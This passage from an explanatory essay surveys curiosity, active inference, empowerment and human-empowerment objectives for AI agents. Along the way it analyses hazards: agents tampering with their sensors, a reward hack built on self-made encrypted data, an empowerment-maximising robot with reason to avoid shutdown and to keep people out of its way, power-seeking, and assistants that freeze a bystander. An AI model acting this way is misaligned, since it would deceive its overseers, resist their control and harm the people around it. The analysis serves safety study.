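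Punjwani and Goldblum got a similar result with random network distillation. Even when they gave the bonus only for correct answers, adding it directly to the training of a small model lowered its maths accuracy from 45.6% to 45.1%. It also made their models worse at general tasks than they had been before this training. The reward covers only maths, so, as Punjwani and Goldblum note, a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still get a high reward.

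They separated the explorer from the model they wanted to keep. The explorer is a copy of the model that trains with the novelty bonus and is allowed to become odd. A filter discards its incorrect, rambling or repetitive solutions and keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem. A second copy learns from those solutions and then trains on correctness alone. With several explorers and several rounds, the second copy reached 51.8%, compared with 47.3% for ordinary training that ran four times as long.

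Others have limited the bonus without a second model. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives it only to correct solutions, and measures surprise against a frozen copy of the model so that the standard of novelty stays fixed. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists about a dozen more attempts, with bonuses for uncertainty, unusual answers and differences in meaning. The methods that work select answers by correctness and use curiosity only to widen the range they select from.

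Whether rewarding curiosity works therefore depends on how reliably answers are checked. A program that compares a number with the right answer is hard to exploit, but for most tasks the judge is a learned model, which is least reliable on unfamiliar answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty for unfamiliarity. They had a model write up to 512 answers to each school maths problem and picked the one that a learned judge scored highest. Without the penalty, accuracy rose to 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512 as the choice increasingly went to strange answers that the judge overrated. Subtracting the penalty from the judge's score raised accuracy at 512 to 81.1%. A curiosity bonus does the opposite, favouring the answers that the judge is most likely to get wrong.

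### The knowledge-seeking agent

The fourth agent in Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box pursues knowledge and nothing else. Like AIXI, it begins with every program that might be the world. Let ρ(h) be the total weight of the programs that remain consistent with the history h. The agent's utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

and it counts only at a fixed distance into the future. The agent therefore chooses whatever will have eliminated the most hypotheses by then, and it will pass up an easy discovery now for a better experiment later. Suppose four equally weighted programs are left. If all four predict the same result from one action and four different results from another, the first action eliminates nothing and the second eliminates three of them.

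This is why the agent doesn't settle in the delusion box. If it programs the box to show a picture, it already knows what it will see, so the picture eliminates none of the hypotheses that include a box. In the previous section's example, all the worlds with a box had a combined weight of 1/8, and the true one had a weight of 2^(−100). To bring the remaining weight below 1/8 and towards 2^(−100), the agent has to study the world behind the box instead of watching its own pictures.

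Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently. Their definition also leaves out chance. All of the agent's hypotheses are deterministic, so each one predicts a fixed sequence of images on a random screen and is either right or wrong. Each look at the eight-image screen would eliminate hypotheses holding about seven-eighths of the remaining weight, and the agent would treat the noisy television as an endless source of facts. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter addressed this in 2013 with a version that maximises information gain and allows hypotheses that include chance.

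Ring and Orseau say that, of their four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one behaves as designed. This is true only because its designers wanted knowledge. A knowledge-seeking robot would fetch apricots for a while to find out how often it succeeds. If the true rate is 0.9, its estimate has a typical error of about 0.09 after 10 attempts and about 0.01 after 1,000. By then it would learn almost nothing from putting another apricot on the plate, and could learn more by putting the apricot in the toaster. Unlike the reward-maximiser, the agent has good reason not to tamper with its sensors, but it uses them to learn, whether or not that helps its users.

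### Minimising surprise

In active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things have the opposite objective and act to keep surprise low. Critics responded with the dark-room objection. If animals minimise surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does much the same when it feeds itself a monotonous sequence from the delusion box.

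Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that animals come with expectations about the life they will lead. Suppose an animal expects to find food 90% of the time and to sit in the dark 1% of the time. Food brings −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits of surprise and darkness brings 6.6 bits, so the animal leaves a dark room. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin, Friston and colleagues (2026) describe this as deliberate design. The agent's desires are probabilities, fixed in advance, that favour particular observations.

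The reply works, but it means that low surprise alone no longer explains what the agent does. The built-in expectations act as a goal, and someone has to write them for a machine. If they are expectations about observations, the problem of the apricot and the screen returns.

Active inference agents choose the action with the lowest expected free energy, G. One version puts preferences on observations and the other puts them on states:

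G = KL[Q(o) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(o | s)]

G = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] + E[H(o | s)]

Q is what the agent expects if it takes the action, P is what it prefers, and KL measures the gap between them. The last term, ambiguity, is the average noise in the observations once the state is known. The results below are for the apricot robot from the first section, with its preference for an apricot set at 0.99, first on the camera image and then on the plate. They are in bits, and lower is better.

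| Action | G with preferences over observations | G with preferences over states |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Hold up the screen | 0.01 | 5.51 |

The first robot holds up the screen and the second fetches the apricot. The second robot needs a fairly strong preference for the apricot to do this, because the camera is always right about the picture on the screen, so holding up the screen removes 0.29 bits of ambiguity. If the robot's preference for an apricot on the plate falls below about 0.56, the reduction in ambiguity outweighs that preference and the robot holds up the screen instead.

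*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) simulates active inference agents with preferences over states in a 5-by-5 grid that has food sources in two opposite corners. Their only strong preference is not to run out of energy. An agent standing on a source can tell for certain whether it holds food, but its reading of any source it is not standing on is random. The ambiguity is therefore 1 bit at a source and 2 bits anywhere else. The active inference agents mostly stayed around one source, where they could eat and get a reliable reading. Another agent, which maximises the variety of its future actions, travelled between the two. Staying near one source is sensible for an animal, but it would not suit a designer who wanted the whole grid searched.

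Glen Berseth and colleagues showed that an agent can do surprisingly well with no built-in preferences. Their system, SMiRL, fits a simple probability model to the states it has encountered so far in an episode and rewards the agent for reaching states that are likely under the model. It learned to dodge fireballs in Doom, to keep a simulated humanoid balanced, and to clear rows in Tetris, where a growing pile of blocks keeps producing new arrangements. All of these worlds become chaotic if the agent does nothing. In a calm world, the easiest way to avoid surprise is to do nothing, which is the dark room problem again.

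### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can also use curiosity to choose which goals to pursue. In 2019, Cédric Colas and colleagues built CURIOUS, a system that controls a simulated robot arm and decides what to practise. The designers supply several kinds of goal, such as moving the gripper to a position, pushing a cube to a target or stacking one cube on another. The system tracks its success rate on each kind and mostly practises the kinds where that rate is changing fastest. It is rewarded for reaching the goal it has picked.

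For example, suppose that in the latest stretch of practice the system's success rate rose by 6 percentage points for pushing and 2 for stacking, and didn't change for reaching, which it has mastered. It would then choose pushing about three times as often as stacking, apart from some choices it makes at random. It rarely practises with a cube that moves by itself beyond the arm's reach, because the success rate stays at zero. The system counts falls in success as well as rises, so it returns to skills it has started to forget.

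This avoids some of the trouble with pure curiosity. The robot has no goal to get better at when it watches the noisy television, and practice gives it skills that people can use. If it has practised "apricot on the plate", someone can later ask for that. But the designers still have to write the list of possible goals and a test for reaching each one. In 2018, Ashvin Nair and colleagues avoided writing a list by having a robot generate pictures and practise making its camera view match them. These goals are again about what the camera sees, so they have all the weaknesses of such goals.

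Learning progress also doesn't measure whether a goal is worth having. A robot could practise throwing plates because its accuracy was improving quickly. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a kitchen the designers would have to restrict the robot's goals, which requires knowing in advance which ones to exclude.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

Schmidhuber has argued that advanced AI systems will be curious and will therefore be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, at least as long as they don't fully understand either. This would give them a reason to preserve both. Elon Musk made a similar case when he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, saying that an AI trying to understand the universe would be good for humanity because a universe with people is much more interesting than one without them.

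The argument has some force because people are complicated, and destroying the only known civilisation would destroy evidence that an agent could never recover. The knowledge-seeking agent plans far enough ahead to take this loss into account, so it would have a reason to keep a rare source of information intact until it had finished studying it.

But the formulas for curiosity contain no term for anyone's welfare. Schmidhuber's qualification is also important, because learning progress and information gain both fall as an agent's understanding grows, so curiosity would protect people least from the most capable systems. While an agent still had more to learn about people, it could learn by experimenting on them. The writer Scott Alexander made this point about Musk's plan in 2023, observing that scientists are curious about fruit flies and that this is seldom good for the flies. An agent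 might also decide that it could learn enough from a few people, or from detailed records of them.

In 2011, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection to Schmidhuber's theory. Schmidhuber's agent earns reward when it finds a shorter way to describe its observations. It could build a device that produces an encrypted stream of data, which looks random, and then reveals the key. The key gives all of that data a short description, so the agent collects an enormous reward for a discovery it arranged itself. Such a device could provide far more reward than human history, and the agent could build as many as it had materials for.

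The game experiments also offer a little evidence. Pathak and colleagues gave their Super Mario Bros. agent no reward for harming anything, but it learned to kill enemies as well as dodge them. The researchers suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, so dealing with the enemies let it reach new places. Those enemies were only moving obstacles in a video game, and a more sophisticated agent might have found them worth studying, but this one gained more from getting past them.

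## Rewarding the agent's own control

A curiosity reward fades as the agent understands its surroundings better. Empowerment, the other well-known intrinsic objective, rewards an agent for being where its actions can affect what happens, however well it knows the place. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) began by observing that having options is useful in many settings. Players of the board game Othello do better when they have more moves available, and high-ranking chimpanzees have a wider choice of mates. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one measure for all such cases that did not require anyone to specify what the options were for.

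### Measuring influence in bits

The measure uses mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a robot has two buttons, one that turns a lamp red and one that turns it green, and presses each half the time. Anyone who sees the lamp knows which button the robot pressed, so the lamp carries 1 bit of information about the robot's action. If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, it carries only 0.53 bits. For actions A and later sensor readings S, the formula is

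I(A; S) = Σ(a, s) p(a) p(s | a) × log₂ [p(s | a) ÷ p(s)]

The ratio in brackets compares how likely a reading is after a particular action with how likely it is overall. If the two are always equal, the actions make no difference to the readings and the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information also depends on the robot's habits. A robot that presses the red button nine times in ten gets only 0.47 bits from a perfect lamp, because the lamp is nearly always red. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the maximum over every possible way of mixing the actions, which engineers call the capacity of a channel. For a sequence of n actions and the sensor reading that follows it,

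E = max(p) I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it does, so the robot with the perfect lamp has an empowerment of 1 bit even if it never presses either button.

If every action has a definite result, empowerment can be calculated by counting the outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and a sensor reports its position. In the open, it can reach 5 different cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. There are 25 sequences of two actions, but many end in the same cell, as north then east and east then north do, so the robot can reach only 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, leaving 3 cells after one step (1.58 bits) and 6 after two (2.58 bits). A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore move out of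 the corner.

In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that the cells with the highest ten-step empowerment tended to be the ones with the shortest average distance to all other cells. Adding a predator would lower the empowerment of cells within its reach without changing their average distance to other cells. Once the agent is dead, all actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

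### Noisy actions and large worlds

Counting fails when a robot's wheels slip, because different actions can then have overlapping results, and the best mix of actions is no longer obvious. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe the standard solution, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, calculate how distinctive its results are, d(a) = Σ(s) p(s | a) × log₂ [p(s | a) ÷ p(s)], where p(s) is the probability of a reading under the current mix of sequences.
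3. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Recalculate d(a) with the new mix and average it over the sequences. This average is the estimate of empowerment. Go back to step 3 until it stops changing.

Suppose a robot can go left, go right or spin, and a spin leaves it in the left or right cell with equal probability. Going left or right has a distinctiveness of 1 bit, while spinning has a distinctiveness of 0 because its results are the same as the average. Each action starts with a probability of 1/3. After one round, left and right each have a probability of 0.4, and spinning has 0.2. The estimate of empowerment rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80, then 0.89, then 0.94. It approaches 1 bit as the probability of spinning goes to zero, because spinning adds nothing to the robot's control.

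The agent uses this mix only to measure how good a place is. To act, it typically compares the places each action would lead to and picks the action with the highest expected empowerment.

The number of sequences grows very quickly. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten. For larger problems, researchers use variational estimates, in which a neural network replaces a probability that is too hard to calculate. In the version that Belikov derives, the network q tries to work out which action the agent took from the situations before and after it, and the reward is

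r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent chose that action. The reward is high when the action was hard to predict beforehand but easy to identify from its result. Its average can never exceed the true empowerment.

In the open part of the grid, a robot that chooses equally among its five actions earns log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/5) = 2.32 bits, which is the true value. In the corner, three of the five actions leave it where it is, so even a perfect network can give each of them a probability of only 1/3. The average reward is then 1.37 bits, compared with a true value of 1.58, because the robot too often chooses actions that have the same result. An estimate can therefore be too low because the network predicts actions poorly or because the agent chooses some actions too often.

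Adding up one-step rewards can also miss control that takes several steps. Belikov's example works like a staircase lamp with two switches. If the robot decides at random whether to flip each switch and sees the lamp only at the end, its two choices together determine whether the lamp is on, but knowing just one of them doesn't help predict it.

Another problem is that smooth movement can make a robot's empowerment infinite wherever it is. If the robot can turn a wheel by any angle and measure the result perfectly, every angle gives a different reading. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) deals with this by adding a little random noise to the simulation, so that very similar results count as the same.

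### What the sensor reports

Empowerment doesn't specify a goal, but someone still has to choose which sensor readings count, and that choice can change what the agent does. Klyubin and colleagues calculated a robot's five-step empowerment on their grid with and without a box. Without the box, the robot can reach 61 cells and has 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere. A box it can push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits nearby, because the robot can control the box's position as well as its own, but only if the sensor reports where the box is. If it doesn't, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, and the robot has no reason to approach the box.

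If the robot's only sensor were a thermometer in a room with the same temperature throughout, it would have zero empowerment, however freely it could move. A robot that could write any of 1,024 patterns to its own camera would have 10 bits of empowerment (log₂ 1,024) without affecting anything else. On the open grid, it would have to look 23 steps ahead to get that much from walking around.

An agent rewarded for its own control can increase the reward by changing what its sensors detect, much like an agent that holds a screen up to its camera. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, treat changes to the sensors as a legitimate way to increase empowerment. They imagine using empowerment to guide the evolution of a creature that lives in total darkness. The creature would tend to lose its eyes, since they show it nothing about the effects of its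 actions. But if it could produce a flash that its eyes could see, evolution would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no other use.

An alternative is to measure control over states, which Jung and colleagues do by replacing the sensor reading in the formula with the next state of the world. The apricot robot from the first section shows the difference. The chance that an apricot ends up on the plate is still 0.9 if the robot works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Its camera is still right 95% of the time, but its screen can now show either a full plate or an empty one.

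| What counts | Empowerment without the screen | Empowerment with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the camera shows an apricot | 0.42 bits | 1 bit |
| Whether the plate holds an apricot | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

The screen more than doubles the robot's control over the picture and adds nothing to its control over the plate. State empowerment therefore removes this reason for tampering, but only because the table measures control over one carefully chosen part of the state. The pattern on a camera is also part of the state. Since actions change the readings by changing the state, empowerment over the complete state is at least as high as empowerment over observations, and the robot that can write 1,024 patterns still has at least 10 bits.

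An agent can also find easy sources of control without tampering with anything. Belikov describes an agent that gets stuck on a real switch with a great many settings. Two agents could also give each other 10 bits by exchanging arbitrary messages from a list of 1,024, as long as each replied predictably. Belikov suggests limiting the agents' energy so that they have to leave the switch to recharge.

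Even when control is measured over the right part of the state, the apricot robot has 0.53 bits of control over the plate whether or not it ever puts an apricot there. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out the state people want if that state offers few options. For example, a robot asked to seal a jar permanently would have a reason to leave it open.

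### Empowered agents in experiments

In some tasks, the useful states are also the ones with the most options. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination. The taxi has to visit these places to do its job, but nobody had specified a reward for going there. Part of the effect arose because dropping off a passenger in the simulation moved the taxi back to the centre and produced a new passenger, which counted as another way to affect the world.

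Empowerment is a better fit for tasks like balancing a pole, where staying in control is most of what the designer wants. An upright pole can go either way, but a fallen one leaves the controller with few possible futures. In Jung and colleagues' simulations, a controller that maximised empowerment learned a model of the physics as it went along and used it to balance the pole from a wide range of starting positions.

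Researchers also use empowerment to help agents explore, although Salge and colleagues point out that it isn't designed for this. An agent that finds a place with many options can stay there without learning anything else. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, warns that adding an exploration bonus to a task's reward can lead to unintended behaviour. Kobayashi's method trains the agent on the task's reward alone. During training, the agent proposes several actions at each step, and a selection rule favours those with higher empowerment. This improved learning on difficult simulated movement tasks.

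Other agents' actions interfere with each agent's control. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat these actions as noise in an agent's own channel. They first tested this on two pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic cord. Each pendulum had its own motor and angle sensor, and maximised its own empowerment. Both could end up upright when their motors were about equally strong, but when one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there while the cord restricted the weaker one.

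Shah and colleagues then made the right-hand pendulum maximise the left-hand pendulum's empowerment instead of its own. This let the left-hand pendulum get upright in many more conditions, including some in which its motor had previously been too weak.

Their second test used a simulated flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Left alone, the flock soon lines up, and each agent loses most of its control over its own heading. When the agents maximised their own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In contrast, Charlesworth and Turner found in 2019 that agents trying to keep many different views available formed a single, aligned flock. Shah and colleagues say the choice of sensor matters, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies used different methods.

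All these results come from simulations, and Shah and colleagues' results also rely on an approximation that treats each agent's actions as small disturbances. The results show that empowerment can produce organised behaviour without a task. Whether that behaviour is useful depends on the physics, the sensors and how strong each agent's motors are.

### Using the options

The maximum occupancy principle, which Jorge Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed in 2024, rewards an agent for using its options as well as having them. At each step, the reward is

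r = −log₂ π(a | s) − β × log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

The first term is the surprise of the agent's own action. The second is the surprise of what follows, weighted by a factor β that the designer chooses. An agent that picks among five actions with equal probability earns an average of 2.32 bits per step from the first term. A dead agent has only one possible action and earns nothing. The agent therefore tries to behave as variably as possible for as long as possible.

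Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested this with β = 0 in the grid with two food sources described in the previous section. The agent wandered widely when its energy was above about half the maximum and headed for food when it fell below that. It travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for an active inference agent that they had tuned to survive about as long. An agent that maximised empowerment found one source and stayed near it.

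The comparison with empowerment isn't quite fair, since the sources were eight moves apart and the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead. The occupancy agent effectively looked about 100 steps ahead. It could do so because the occupancy value of a place can be calculated from those of neighbouring places, whereas the researchers had to calculate empowerment separately for every place by trying every sequence of actions. That is a practical advantage, but the experiment doesn't show which objective would do better if both agents looked equally far ahead.

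With β = 0, the occupancy principle's reward also doesn't depend on whether actions have any effect. A robot in a corner can choose among five actions and receive the full 2.32 bits, even though three of them leave it in the same cell. If nothing on the grid can harm it, every cell has the same value and it moves entirely at random. A robot maximising empowerment would move into the open. With a positive β, the noisy television problem returns, because the robot receives 3β bits each time it looks at the eight-image screen. Empowerment gives no reward for looking at the same screen, because the robot's actions don't determine the image. The occupancy principle would suit a machine that has to keep moving around without running out of power, but it gives less guidance about where a machine should be to get something done.

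### Control as an end in itself

Klyubin and colleagues suggested that an agent with no better idea of what to do should seek status, money, power and control. People who work on AI safety usually treat this tendency as a hazard and explain it as a means to something else. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues argued that agents pursuing a wide range of rewards would tend to seek power because it would help them get those rewards. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an ideal agent would seek power as an end as well as a means.

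Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of the ideal reward-maximiser AIXI that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. It predicts its own future actions, using a weighted mixture of possible policies, where AIXI would search through every plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the gap between this mixture, ζ, and the best policy, π*. They then derive the equation

variational empowerment = mutual information − Σ KL(π* ‖ ζ)

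where KL again measures the gap. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks towards zero and the variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises empowerment by improving its policy. The result assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that it has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can estimate empowerment in practice. They report no experiments.

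The equation supports a weaker conclusion. Variational empowerment is an estimate of the agent's control, and closing the gap makes the estimate accurate without increasing that control. A robot in the corner of a grid could raise its estimate from 1.2 bits to the correct 1.58 without moving into the open, where its empowerment would be 2.32 bits. The derivation also uses the probability that a policy will choose an action, instead of the probability of the action given its result, which variational empowerment requires.

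Hayashi and Takahashi's own account of the penalty supports the same conclusion. They say that the penalty doesn't change which policy is best, and that the agent eventually earns as much reward as AIXI. With the penalty's weight set to zero, the agent is the original Self-AIXI. So if the fully trained agent seeks power, it does so because power brings reward, which is the explanation Hayashi and Takahashi set out to extend.

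They are right about agents that have empowerment written into their objective. Such an agent prefers the place with more control when two places offer the same reward, and it will also give up some reward to get there. Suppose a designer adds 0.1 to a robot's reward for each bit of two-step empowerment. Being in the open is then worth 0.11 more per step than being in a corner, so the robot will give up as much as 0.11 of task reward per step to be in the open. Neither finishing the task nor capping its reward removes this motive. Switching the robot off takes its empowerment to zero, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even when every plate has an apricot on it. An occupancy agent has a similar reason, because a machine that is off has only one available action.

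How much power such an agent would seek depends on what its designers chose to measure. A robot that looks two steps ahead gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. A sensor with 16 possible readings limits empowerment to 4 bits, and an agent that has reached the limit can't gain by acquiring anything more. A robot that gets its 10 bits from writing to its own camera might seek little beyond the camera and a secure power supply, much like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. An agent with a long horizon and sensors that cover much of the world would have far more to gain from seeking power.

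An agent rewarded for its own control could also gain by limiting what others do. In Shah and colleagues' formula, other agents' actions are noise that reduces an agent's control over its own future. The strong pendulum restricted the weak one, even though the strong pendulum's sensor reported only its own angle. A person walking around the kitchen would also count as noise under this formula, so a robot that maximised its own empowerment would have a reason to make that person easier to predict, or to keep them out of the room.

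## Rewarding the control that people keep

A robot that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to keep people out of its way. The same formula can instead reward the robot for how much control a person has. Suppose someone can't reach the apricots on a high shelf. Nothing she does affects whether the plate holds an apricot, so her empowerment over the plate is zero. If the robot moves the apricots to the table, she can put one on the plate or leave it empty, and her empowerment rises to 1 bit. The robot has helped her without knowing whether she wants an apricot.

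The main appeal of rewarding a robot for the control people keep is that the robot doesn't need to know a person's goal, so it can't get the goal wrong, and it leaves the decision to her. The better-established approach is for the robot to work out what the person wants and help her get it.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this second approach as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and θ, a description of what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching her. The robot's objective is always the person's reward, so seeing her make coffee every morning doesn't make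 it want coffee for itself.

Sharing a reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, she can make two items of stationery, after which the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, and the robot starts out thinking every way of dividing a total value of 1 between them is equally likely. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if she did that with the robot, it would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best action therefore depends on what the robot believes at the time, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out. The robot also needs a good model of how people act.

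For years, researchers could solve these games only when they had a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a Minecraft player build a house without seeing the plan. Each block correctly placed or removed earns a point, and each mistake loses one. A standard learning algorithm taught the assistant to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong. The researchers then trained a network to predict the finished house and the player's next action, and used those predictions to plan. With a simulated player, the new assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert.

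Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated player that combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play, because models that assumed near-perfect play predicted real players' actions poorly.

### Clearing the way

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed that a robot maximise a person's empowerment when it is likely to guess her goal wrong. They imagine a robot that controls four doors and a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal guesses B and opens only that door. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

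They tested the idea in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person and only the robot could move them. When she started in the centre, she always reached her goal with the empowering robot, in an average of 4.8 steps. She also always succeeded with a robot that inferred her goal from two candidates, and needed only 2.6 steps, if the true goal was one of them. Her success rate fell to 55% if it wasn't, and to 50% if the robot treated every cell as a candidate. She failed when the robot put a block on the goal itself. She then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no further evidence about what she wanted.

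Twenty people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft down to a marked site, with a software copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded only the result, and 33% of the time when Du and colleagues added a small bonus for keeping the craft controllable. They measured controllability by the variance in where the craft ended up after random actions, a rough substitute for empowerment. When the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because a hovering craft can reach more places than a landed one.

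Sampling possible futures becomes impractical in larger worlds, so Myers, Ellis and colleagues (*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, 2024) measure effective empowerment, the control a person has when she behaves as she normally does. They train two networks to predict later states, one using the person's current action and one without it. The robot's reward is higher when knowing her action improves the prediction. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with this assistant, 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward and 69 with one that acted at random. This assistant's lead was smaller in the other two kitchens, and no real people took part.

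Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses good actions, and e is about 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. This average treats every possible way of distributing reward among the states as equally likely, so the result doesn't guarantee any reward to someone who cares about one particular state. The proof also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that the robot looks far enough ahead.

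Effective empowerment also underestimates the freedom of people with settled habits. Someone who always puts an apricot on the plate has zero effective empowerment over what is on the plate, because her action never varies, even though she could leave the plate empty whenever she liked.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest the next piece of a computer program. Users often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong guess about what they intended. The method needs no ratings from users, only finished programs:

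1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model read the part before the cut, without seeing the problem the program solves, and give a probability to each successive token (a word or word-fragment) of what actually comes next.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, and stop before the product falls below 2^(−η), where η is a threshold that the designer chooses.
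4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch of the program and no more.

With η = 0.32, the product of the tokens' probabilities has to stay above 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6, the product is 0.90 after three tokens and 0.54 after four, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The method relates to empowerment because a person's next token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than the token's own unpredictability allows. Writing predictable text therefore gives her little control, and she loses little if the assistant writes it. But unpredictable text doesn't always give her more control. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, yet the assistant stops there too. The method trains the assistant to stop when it is unsure,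 which is a good rule, but the assistant's uncertainty is only a loose measure of anyone's control.

Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The language model Gemma-3-27B wrote the solutions, so even the "human" programs in the training data were machine-written. The same model then stood in for the programmer on 554 problems from the LiveCodeBench test, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding up to ten tokens of its own at a time. The comparison included untrained assistants, with and without a limit of 10 or 20 tokens per suggestion, and assistants trained to suggest the next 10 tokens, the next 20, or a random number from 1 to 30. The empowerment method led to the most solved problems with all three assistant models. With Llama-3.1-8B, it more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative.

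Eighteen people then tried two assistants based on Llama-3.1-8B, without knowing which was which. Each person worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes and spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant. The empowerment assistant used a much looser threshold, η = 4, and the other was the untrained model with a 20-token limit.

| | Empowerment training | Untrained, 20-token limit |
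|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. A smaller majority (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance. The figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions each from the empowerment assistant and 21 from the other, so they seem to have liked it because it interrupted them less, not because it wrote more of their code. The study didn't include the assistants trained on fixed lengths, and it doesn't show whether people would prefer this method to other ways of making an assistant suggest less.

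### When helping one person costs another

Most places where a robot might work contain more than one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, which reappears elsewhere once reached, and the assistant moves boxes to help the user. The researchers count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. For each kind of assistant, they generated 100 layouts and trained the assistant with two objectives, the user's empowerment and the user's inferred goal.

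| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants that could only push boxes ended up on the bystander's goal. Others built a narrow passage and stood in it. The assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing the bystander offered less advantage.

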